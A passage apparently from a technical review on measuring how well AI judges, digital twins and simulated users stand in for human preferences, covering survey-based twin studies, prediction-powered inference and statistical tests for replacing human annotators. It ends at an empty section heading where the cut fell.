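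A judge can score above chance without learning anything from the profile. On the chatbot conversations from PRISM, GPT-4's overall accuracy was about 73% whether it was given the full profile or only its least important feature. It was probably relying on what most people like. On the opinion surveys, however, the full profile raised accuracy from about 59% to 63%.

Dong and colleagues' remedy was to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only the judgments with high scores. GPT-4's most certain judgments were right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys. But they covered only 12% and 16% of the comparisons, so most would still need another method.

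Eight users in the study by Balepur and colleagues wrote 144 descriptions of needs and interests, then rated answers tailored to those descriptions. They rated a chatbot trained on inferred descriptions as serving their written needs better than one with ordinary preference training. This is stronger evidence than the doctoral students' agreement with GPT-4o, because the raters knew what they had meant. However, each person wrote 18 descriptions on average, so some of the needs were probably imagined rather than the writer's own.

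### Learning from a person's own judgments

*PERSONAJUDGE*, by He and colleagues, replaces the profile with examples of a person's judgments and tests the predictions on that person's other judgments. Trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could also choose "neutral". Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. The researchers drew examples from 40 of those pairs and kept the other 60 for testing.

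After judging, the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The interface had also recorded their clicks and the time they spent on each part of the page. For each new judgment, a language model read up to eight examples and predicted first whether the annotator would have a preference and then, if so, which answer they would prefer. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and four different example counts. Random guessing would score 33%.

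| Information given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices, records and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The reasons helped most, perhaps because they state the annotator's criteria in words. The interface records made the predictions worse, though a summary of reading times might work better than the raw list of events the model received. Collecting reasons took roughly five times as long per item as collecting the records, but accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples.

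To test whether a person's examples did more than show the model how the task works, He and colleagues replaced them with examples from other annotators. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with the person's own examples, so the model learned something about the individual.

The best overall set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness, up from 48.2% without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, up from 50.0%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked this set-up from 64 combinations by its results on the test items. Across all 64, the average gains were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

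As the comparison with PRISM-X showed, the method did not reliably beat a constant guess of each annotator's most common answer. The model was much less accurate for annotators who often chose "neutral" on helpfulness (correlation −0.89). Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, its accuracy on one correlated only weakly with its accuracy on the other (0.18). He and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the same pairs twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the annotators' own inconsistency.

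## Digital twins tested on survey answers held back

He and colleagues predicted people's judgments from up to eight earlier ones. A digital twin uses a much longer record, such as hundreds of a person's survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview. Researchers put the record in a language model's prompt, tell the model to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's real answers, which they left out of the prompt. Most of these tests are about opinions, habits and economic choices rather than chatbots, but they show how much a model can learn about one person from a long record.

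### How the test works

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (*Twin-2K-500*, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds that took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds had 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on biased thinking and a study of what people would buy at given prices. The researchers held back the answers to the experiments and the price questions, 88 in all, and gave the rest to GPT-4.1-mini as text. The same people answered the 88 questions again two to four weeks later, which gave a baseline for how consistently people repeat their own answers.

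The score for each answer depends on how far the twin missed:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On a yes-or-no question it is either 1 or 0. The twins averaged 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when they answered the same questions again. But near misses get so much partial credit that random answers scored 59.2%. The twins therefore beat random guessing by 12.5 percentage points, just over half the 22.5 points by which people's own repeated answers beat it.

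In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and views, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers scored the twins on 150 of its questions, after removing 27 that overlapped with the interview. The table gives results from the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy is the share of exact matches.

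| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis with GPT-4o had reached 83% of self-consistency with interviews and 86% with both sources. Three of the interview study's researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

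The records didn't help with everything. In five economic games played for real money, twins with both sources predicted people's choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for every person would have given an error of 0.28.

### The same people, new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions using each person's full record, 14 demographic facts, or no personal information.

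| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is about as high as in the original test, but adding hundreds of further answers to the demographics raised it by only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The researchers calculated the correlation across people separately for each outcome. The full record clearly improved the correlation, but the average of about 0.2 is still low. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

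### High accuracy without information about the person

Suppose 85% of people answer yes to a question. A twin that answers yes for everyone is 85% accurate. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the twin's accuracy is 94% of their self-consistency. But it can't identify who would say no, and Peng and colleagues would count its correlation as zero because its answers never vary.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from the same paper, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, while twins built from full records answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the answers from the full-record twins are in the right order.

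In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared the twins' accuracy with that of a constant answer. For each question, they predicted that every participant would give the average answer of the others. This prediction beat the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, they calculated that it reached 92.6% of self-consistency, against 89.0% for the twins.

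The high accuracy of these twins doesn't demonstrate knowledge of individuals. The constant answer is a fair test of that, even though it isn't a practical replacement for a twin. It requires asking other people the same question first, which companies want twins partly to avoid.

The interview study's twins pass a version of this test. The best ones scored 13.5 points higher than guessing the most common answer would have, which is two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. The choice of measure therefore explains why the two papers on the Twin-2K-500 participants seem to disagree, but not why the interview twins did so much better.

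The questions probably explain much of that. The General Social Survey covers subjects such as religion, family and work, which people also discussed in their interviews. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann had similarly good results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. They randomly split its questions into 728 for building twins and 183 for testing them, and the average correlation reached 0.59. Many of the test questions concerned jobs, housing or migration, where a person's other answers can nearly determine the response. By contrast, Peng and colleagues often asked about things the records didn't cover in their new studies.

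### Why longer records add little

Ahn and colleagues divide each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average for the question} + \text{general tendency} + \text{specific reaction} + \text{noise}$$

A person's general tendency is how far their answers lie above or below average across all questions. Their specific reaction is how far their answer to one question differs from what that tendency would predict, as when someone who rates most things highly dislikes one product. Noise is the change in a person's answer when they answer the same question again. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, so the researchers could estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people.

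| Part of the answer | Share of the differences between people | Share of this part that the twins predicted |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | About a third |
| Specific reaction | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | |

The stable parts add up to 61.2%, so human inconsistency accounts for less than half of what the twins missed. A person's earlier answer to the same question predicted 58% of the specific reaction.

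A long record helps predict a specific reaction only if it contains something relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins' predictions of specific reactions accounted for 13.4% of the differences between people. On 29 questions about other subjects, they accounted for only 0.4%, although specific reactions made up about half of the differences in both sets.

The model may also fail to use relevant information. A simple statistical model trained on the same records and on other people's answers to each question explained 15.4% of the differences between people, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The records therefore contain more relevant information than the twins used, but even the statistical model's result was far below 61.2%.

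Fine-tuning on human answers didn't solve the problem. In the data from the 19 new studies, it raised the spread of predictions for a typical question from 63% to 93% of the spread in human answers, but the predictions captured less than half as much of individuals' specific reactions as before. A population of twins can therefore look more realistic while matching the individuals less well.

### Where personas did better in a Dutch panel

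Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used data from the Dutch LISS panel, which has surveyed the same households for years. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 onwards, with 500 people in each of two tasks. In the task of predicting answers to the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers in full.

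The personas helped more with reproducing the distribution of a population's answers. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.53 to 0.31. That improvement was fairly easy to achieve, because without personas the model receives the same prompt 500 times and its answers are likely to vary little. The personas came closest to the human distributions on family, politics and religion, and did worse on leisure, personality and social life, which depend more on personal experience.

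The personas were most accurate on questions where people mostly agreed and least accurate for people with unusual answers. Predicting the same answer for everyone also works well when most people agree, and Jia and colleagues did not compare the personas with the majority answer. When they grouped people by similar answers, the personas' answers produced almost entirely different groups. A researcher could therefore use such personas to spot questions on which nearly everyone will agree, but not to find out what kinds of people are in the population.

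### How many people could twins replace?

A survey researcher may need only an average, not a prediction for each person. If digital twins supply some information about the people left out of a study, the researcher could interview fewer people and estimate the average just as precisely. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) calculated how far twins could reduce the number of people needed for 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. They assumed that the researcher corrects the twins' answers with real ones, using a method called prediction-powered inference.

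If $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers among people who saw the same version of a question, the largest possible saving is roughly

$$\text{share of participants saved} = \rho^2$$

The median correlation was 0.028, which would reduce the number of participants needed by less than one in a thousand. The highest, 0.26, would reduce it by 6.7%. A 10% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.32, so these twins could not have made up for the missing participants in a study that fell 10% short of its planned size.

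One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is worded in terms of losses instead of gains. The change in wording moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who read the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave no useful indication of who was more willing to take the risk.

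The twins didn't reliably reproduce average results either. Their effect had the same direction as the human one in only seven of the 12 experiments, and its size was sometimes far off. GPT-4o put the chatbots in roughly the right order in the PRISM-X experiment, but these twins would often have been wrong about which of two conditions scored higher.

In a separate test on attitudes towards opposing political parties, where party membership should help prediction, the best of six newer and older models had an average correlation of 0.22. The predictions could still reduce the number of participants needed by at most 6.9%. By the same formula, the German twins' correlation of 0.59 could reduce it by about a third in a survey that estimates an average. The possible reduction therefore depends heavily on the question, and a researcher needs some real answers to estimate it.

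### From survey answers to judgments about AI

Surveys are well suited to studying proxies because everyone answers the same questions, and a second round shows which differences between people are stable. The PRISM-X participants never repeated their rankings, so nobody can separate stable preferences from noise in them this way.

But a person's choice between two chatbot answers depends on the details of both texts, and a survey record may contain little information about how that person reacts to them. If such choices depend mostly on reactions to the specific texts, twins built from general surveys will predict them poorly. The Twin-2K-500 record contains no choices between chatbot answers, so it can't be used to test this.

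Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than the people they modelled, and considered targeted online advertising less intrusive. If the same tendency affected their ratings of an AI assistant, those ratings would be too high, though a comparison between two assistants could still be right if both were overrated equally. The twins were also better than average at ranking people on questions about technology, so they might help identify who is more sceptical of an AI system even if they understate how sceptical people are.

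Twins also have trouble setting aside the underlying model's knowledge. Toubia and colleagues asked participants how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after showing them a high or low number, which tends to pull people's guesses towards it. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. In another question, about 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10% risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did. A twin that can identify the right answer could therefore fail to predict when an assistant's users would believe a confident mistake or reject sound advice.

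## Correcting a model's scores with a small human sample

The estimates of how many survey participants digital twins could replace assumed that researchers would still question some real people and use their answers to correct the twins. The same approach works for AI judges, reward models and simulated users. A team has the proxy score many answers, then has people judge a random audit sample that the proxy also scores. The team can compare the human and proxy scores on this sample to estimate the proxy's average error, then subtract that error from the overall score.

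### Two ways to correct a score

One method starts from the formula for the approval rate $p$ that a proxy reports, given its sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$. Solving that formula for the true approval rate $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. In the earlier example, people approve 70% of system A's answers and 65% of system B's. The proxy approves 69% of 10,000 answers from A and 76% of 10,000 from B. People then judge 400 other answers from each system. In a typical audit of A, they approve 280 answers, of which the proxy approves 252, and reject 120, of which the proxy rejects 96. This gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so the corrected rate is (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 70%. For B, the sensitivity is also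 0.9 but the specificity is 0.5, so the corrected rate is 0.26 / 0.4, or 65%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, skips the error rates. It takes the proxy's average score and subtracts the proxy's average error on the audit sample:

$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j - h_j)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the proxy approves an answer and $h$ is 1 if the person does. The first sum runs over the $n$ answers that only the proxy scored, and the second over the $m$ audited ones. In B's audit, the proxy approves 304 of the 400 answers (76%) and people approve 260 (65%). The proxy's error is therefore 11 points, and subtracting it from 76% gives 65%. The formula also works for marks out of ten.

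Both methods correct only averages. The proxy still approves half of B's bad answers, so it is no better than before at predicting what a particular person would want.

### How precise the corrected scores are

The variance of the PPI estimate, whose square root is the standard error, has one part for each sample:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat t) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - (p-t)^2}{m}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the share of answers on which the proxy and people disagree, 13% for A and 24% for B. With 10,000 proxy scores, the first term is tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on the audit. An estimate from the 400 human labels alone has a variance of $t(1-t)/m$, so PPI helps only if the proxy's errors vary less than the human labels do. For A, the variance of the proxy's errors is 0.13 and that of the human labels is 0.21. For B, both are about 0.23, so the proxy adds nothing.

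A tuned version, PPI++, gets some value even from B's scores. It starts from the average human label in the audit, $\bar h$, and adjusts it:

$$\hat t_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar s_n - \bar s_m)$$

The bracket is the proxy's average on the large sample minus its average on the audit sample. If the audit happens to contain unusually good answers, people will approve more of them than usual, and the proxy probably will too, so the bracket partly measures how much better those answers are than usual. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. The best values are about 0.66 for A and 0.48 for B.

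The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the example. All figures except those in the last column are standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | System A | System B | Gap between them | Chance of ranking A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, uncorrected | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Almost none |
| 400 human labels alone | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 93% |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 82% |
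| PPI | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 95% |
| Tuned PPI | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 97% |

All the corrections restore the right ranking on average, but none is precise enough to establish the 5-point gap. Even with tuned PPI, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 5.3 points. The team would need to audit about 950 answers per system to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, or collect about 1,370 human labels per system without the proxy.

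The sensitivity–specificity correction does worse here than ignoring the proxy. For B, it divides by 0.4, which multiplies every error in the numerator by 2.5. It also uses the audit only to estimate the proxy's error rates, and leaves out the direct evidence that people approved 260 of 400 answers. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than this correction in large samples, provided the audited answers are typical of the rest. For approve-or-reject judgments, they show that tuned PPI is as precise as any method of this kind can be.

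Lee and colleagues tried the sensitivity–specificity correction on older votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of them as the audit. It removed most of the bias in six chatbots' win rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide. They also estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on this task, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat an equal number of human votes. To do so with equal sensitivity and specificity and a true win rate of 50%, a judge would need to be right about 85% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Tuned PPI has no such threshold because it can give a poor judge little weight.

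### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the labels

With unlimited proxy scores, tuned PPI is as precise as a human-only evaluation with

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy's verdicts and people's. This factor is 1.9 for system A and 1.25 for system B. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it cannot exceed 2 when the judge is weaker than the system it judges.

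Their theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random audit, and a correction that is unbiased whatever the judge's errors are. "Weaker" means the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system succeeds, with both rates at 50% or more. For example, if people approve 98% of a system's answers, a weaker judge matches people's verdicts at most 98% of the time, so approving every answer would be at least as accurate.

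Such a judge can still help by flagging suspicious answers. Imagine 1,000 answers of which people would reject 20. The judge flags all 20, along with 20 good ones, so the judge and the system are both right 98% of the time. The 960 unflagged answers are all good, and half of the 40 flagged ones are bad. This leaves about half of the original variance, so each human label used with the judge is as informative as 1.96 labels without it.

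Dorner and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a judge can at best approach this kind of case. They first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat tuned PPI with the same data. They then write $\rho^2$ in terms of the judge's specificity, its accuracy and the system's success rate, and find the largest value the assumptions allow. For any given accuracy and success rate, $\rho^2$ is largest when the specificity is 0 or 1. It is at most 1/9 when the specificity is 0, and when the specificity is 1 it rises towards 1/2 as the judge's accuracy and the system's success rate both approach 1. A value of 1/2 would give a factor of 2.

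In the experiments, the factor usually stayed below 2 even when the judge was stronger than the model it evaluated. The experiments used the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with its answer key as the standard, and MT-Bench, with expert votes as the standard. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the probability that a judge gave to each answer instead raised the factor, but not above 2 for the strongest systems.

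The theorem's condition often fails when people's preferences are the standard. The proxy in the example matches people on 87% of A's answers and 76% of B's, so it is right more often than people approve of the systems' answers. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to such cases. They show that using a judge that errs half as often as the system fails could be equivalent to having up to four times as many human labels, but the actual factors for A and B are still below 2.

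For comparisons between two similar systems, the factor can be calculated from the judge's rate of agreement with people. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer, an agreement rate of $a$ gives $\rho = 2a - 1$. The table applies this formula to agreement rates from earlier studies.

| Judge and task | Agreement with people | Value of one human label |
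|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* | 65% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 with PRISM users' profiles | 73% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench, without ties | 85% | 1.96 |

The last figure is too high for close contests, where GPT-4 agreed with the experts only about 70% of the time. At that rate, each human label combined with GPT-4's scores would be worth 1.19 human labels used alone.

As with digital twins, high agreement can be worthless when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people approve 90% of answers and a proxy approves 90% at random, the two agree 82% of the time. The proxy's approval rate is correct, but its scores can't replace any human labels because they are unrelated to which answers people approve.

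### Where to spend the audit budget

Adding more proxy scores soon stops helping, because the remaining error comes from the audit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI to product search, measuring how many of the top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more searches by hand. But judgments of 3,000 searches gave nearly the same result. Judging all 60,000 cost $946, so judging 3,000 would have cost about $47.

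Divekar, who works at Amazon, also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system from 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments. The uncorrected AI scores could not separate the versions. A later experiment on customers confirmed the corrected ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three versions has a one in six chance of being right.

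Lee and colleagues propose choosing the mix of audited answers. Let $m_0$ be the number that people reject and $m_1$ the number that they approve. For an accurate judge, the sensitivity–specificity correction is most precise when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

The rule puts more of the audit where the judge makes more errors and where the answers are more common. For system B, the sample would include about 165 rejected answers and 235 approved ones, compared with 140 and 260 in a typical random sample. This lowers the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.8 points. The rule is also hard to follow when the standard is people's preferences, because nobody knows which answers people will reject until they have judged them. The small pilot that Lee and colleagues suggest for estimating the error rates doesn't solve that problem.

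A team can, however, choose which answers to audit by how confident the judge is. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) sort answers into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, audit some from each, and combine the corrected results. They can audit more answers from groups with less certain labels without biasing the total, because they weight each group by its share of all answers.

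The method also introduces a little bias to reduce random error. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together from all the data, but restricts the error rates to ranges that the audit makes plausible. These ranges narrow as the audit grows. For system A's sensitivity, the range would be about 14 points wide with 40 audited answers and about 4 points wide with 400.

In tests, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't sort answers into groups. With groups, the reduction was up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The factor-of-two theorem covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly limit this one.

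### When the audited cases differ from the rest

A team that reuses an old audit must assume that some property of the proxy's errors has not changed. PPI requires the average error to be the same in the audit and the new data. The sensitivity–specificity correction requires the same sensitivity and specificity, but allows the approval rate to change. In simulations by Lee and colleagues that changed only the approval rate, their sensitivity–specificity correction remained unbiased, while PPI became biased.

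The earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, approves the correct share of answers when people approve 75%, so an audit at that rate finds an average error of zero. On harder answers, of which people would approve only 50%, the judge approves 60%, and PPI based on that audit leaves the score at 60%. Tuned PPI is further off, at about 66%, because it gives weight to the old approval rate. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

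That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change, as they do between systems A and B. The second row below shows the result of auditing only A and using that audit to correct B's score.

| Case | True rate | Sensitivity–specificity correction | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder answers, same error rates | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| System B, corrected with A's audit | 65% | 80% | 77% |

Both corrections make B's score worse than the uncorrected 76%. A team comparing systems therefore needs to audit each one, and to repeat the audit after training a system further, because optimising against a proxy tends to produce answers that the proxy misjudges. Divekar also warns that gradual changes in what users ask can spoil a correction.

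Who judges the audit sample matters as much as which cases are in it. If outsiders judge it, the correction moves the score towards the outsiders' approval rate, however many answers they judge. Estimating the users' own approval rate requires users to judge the sample.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some teams want to know when they can stop paying annotators and use a model's labels without correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test for this. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then takes each annotator in turn:

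1. It sets that annotator aside and treats the other people's labels as the standard.
2. For each item, it checks whether the model or the annotator agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
3. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. It subtracts a margin from the annotator's rate, because human labels cost more, and checks whether the model's rate is reliably higher than the result.

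Suppose the model does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85%, and the margin is 10 points. The model beats that annotator if there is enough evidence that its rate is above 75%, the annotator's rate minus the margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after adjusting for multiple comparisons. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one of four prompting methods.

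The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when thousands of users each cast a few votes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror helped to develop a successor without this requirement, presented in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026). It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A model passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that the swap increases disagreement by no more than a tenth.

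Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, as did none of the 36 that were less accurate.

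The test becomes too lenient when people barely agree. If a random label replaces one of three human labels, two of the three pairs agree only by chance, so agreement falls by about two-thirds. Human agreement of 0.30 would fall by 0.20, more than the permitted 0.07. Human agreement of 0.05 would fall by only 0.03, less than the permitted 0.095, so a model that guesses at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that level.

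### Why a passing model cannot stand in for the user

A model can score well on both tests by always giving the majority's view, because both reward agreement with other annotators. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. Two users chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the short answer agrees with a random user 70% of the time. The model would look like a better annotator than a typical user, yet it would be wrong about the same 30% of users every time.

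Omar and colleagues say that their main test checks only for the signal that annotators share, and they offer two variants for studies of differing views. One fails a model that makes the labels agree too much. The other runs the test separately within each group of annotators. On chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. This doesn't prove that they misjudge that group, because a model can also fail when the data are too uncertain to show that it is good enough. Passing within a group also wouldn't show that a model can predict what an individual member wants.

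The tests also can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators. GPT-4 guessed strangers' survey answers almost as accurately as a crowdworker, but both were wrong in more than a third of cases.

Neither test checks whether a model judges different systems equally well. A model could pass when tested on a mixture of answers from systems A and B, and still rank B first because it scores B's bad answers too high.

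## Designs that collect fresh human choices, and their limits

The human judgments in an audit depend on who the judges are, what they can see, and whether the assistant or the proxy has already learned from them.

### Design choices and the errors they prevent

| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Users judge answers to their own requests | Outsiders and an AI judge agree with each other, but both misread the user |
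| Participants see unlabelled answers in random order | A company's reputation or an answer's position decides the comparison |
| Test participants supplied no data for the proxy | The proxy seems accurate because it has already learned about these people |
| Participants choose after the assistant's training data ends | The assistant has already seen the choices that should test it |
| Researchers improve the proxy with one set of human data and test it with another | Repeated adjustments fit the quirks of the test data |
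| Participants judge some answers twice | Researchers blame the proxy for people's own inconsistency |
| People repeat some easy and some hard simulated tasks | The average hides opposite errors on easy and hard tasks |

Randomising the order of answers matters for people as well as for AI judges. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two chatbots. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the chatbot on the left. A chatbot also had an advantage if it came from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects its rankings for both biases.

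Personalised assistants are hard to disguise completely. If an answer mentions the user's dog, the user can tell which assistant has a memory, and the novelty of being remembered may wear off.

A personalised assistant must learn from the people it serves, so researchers can separate its training data from its test data only by date. PRISM-X did this by returning to the same people two years later. A simulator can learn entirely from other people. Zhou and colleagues chose not to train one on their participants' conversations, because those conversations would then no longer have been a valid test. They also recommend that the tasks people repeat cover every domain, and that researchers report whether the ranking and the main conclusions still hold.

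### A protocol for comparing two personalised assistants

Suppose a company wants to replace assistant A with assistant B, which draws on more of each user's past chats. In a large simulation, users prefer B 60% of the time. The company could test this finding in five steps:

1. It invites a random sample of its users and recruits 400 who agree to share their chat history, balanced by age and by how often they use the assistant. None of them supplied data for the simulator.
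2. Both assistants learn from each participant's chats up to a fixed date. Four weeks later, each participant submits eight requests that they currently want help with.
3. Simulated users try all eight requests with both assistants. The company randomly picks two of the four on which the assistants did better and two of the four on which they did worse. It stores the simulator's predicted choice for each.
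4. The participant discusses each of the four requests with both assistants side by side, without knowing which is which. Every message goes to both. After at least three messages, the participant chooses the better assistant.
5. Two weeks later, participants reread two of their four pairs of conversations with the sides swapped and choose again. They also report whether they followed the advice and how it turned out.

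Before step 4, the company publishes the versions of the assistants and the simulator, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants, and the result that would overturn the simulated finding. The main measure is B's share of the 1,600 choices.

One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so 1,600 choices contain less information than 1,600 independent votes. With $N$ people, $k$ choices each and a correlation $r$ between one person's choices, the equivalent number of independent votes is

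$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, the 1,600 choices are worth 1,000 independent votes, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points.

| Share of choices for B | 95% interval | Verdict on the simulated finding |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 54.9% to 61.1% | The ranking holds, and the size of the lead is plausible |
| 54% | 50.9% to 57.1% | The ranking holds, but the simulated lead was too large |
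| 51% | 47.9% to 54.1% | The simulated lead was too large, and the ranking is unsettled |
| 45% | 41.9% to 48.1% | The ranking was wrong |

The stored predictions test whether the simulator predicts individual choices better than always guessing the more popular assistant would. The repeated choices provide the self-consistency baseline.

The test recruits only people willing to share their chat history. Those who refuse may also dislike an assistant that remembers it, so the test could still overstate B's appeal to all users.

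### HUMAINE, a standing human evaluation

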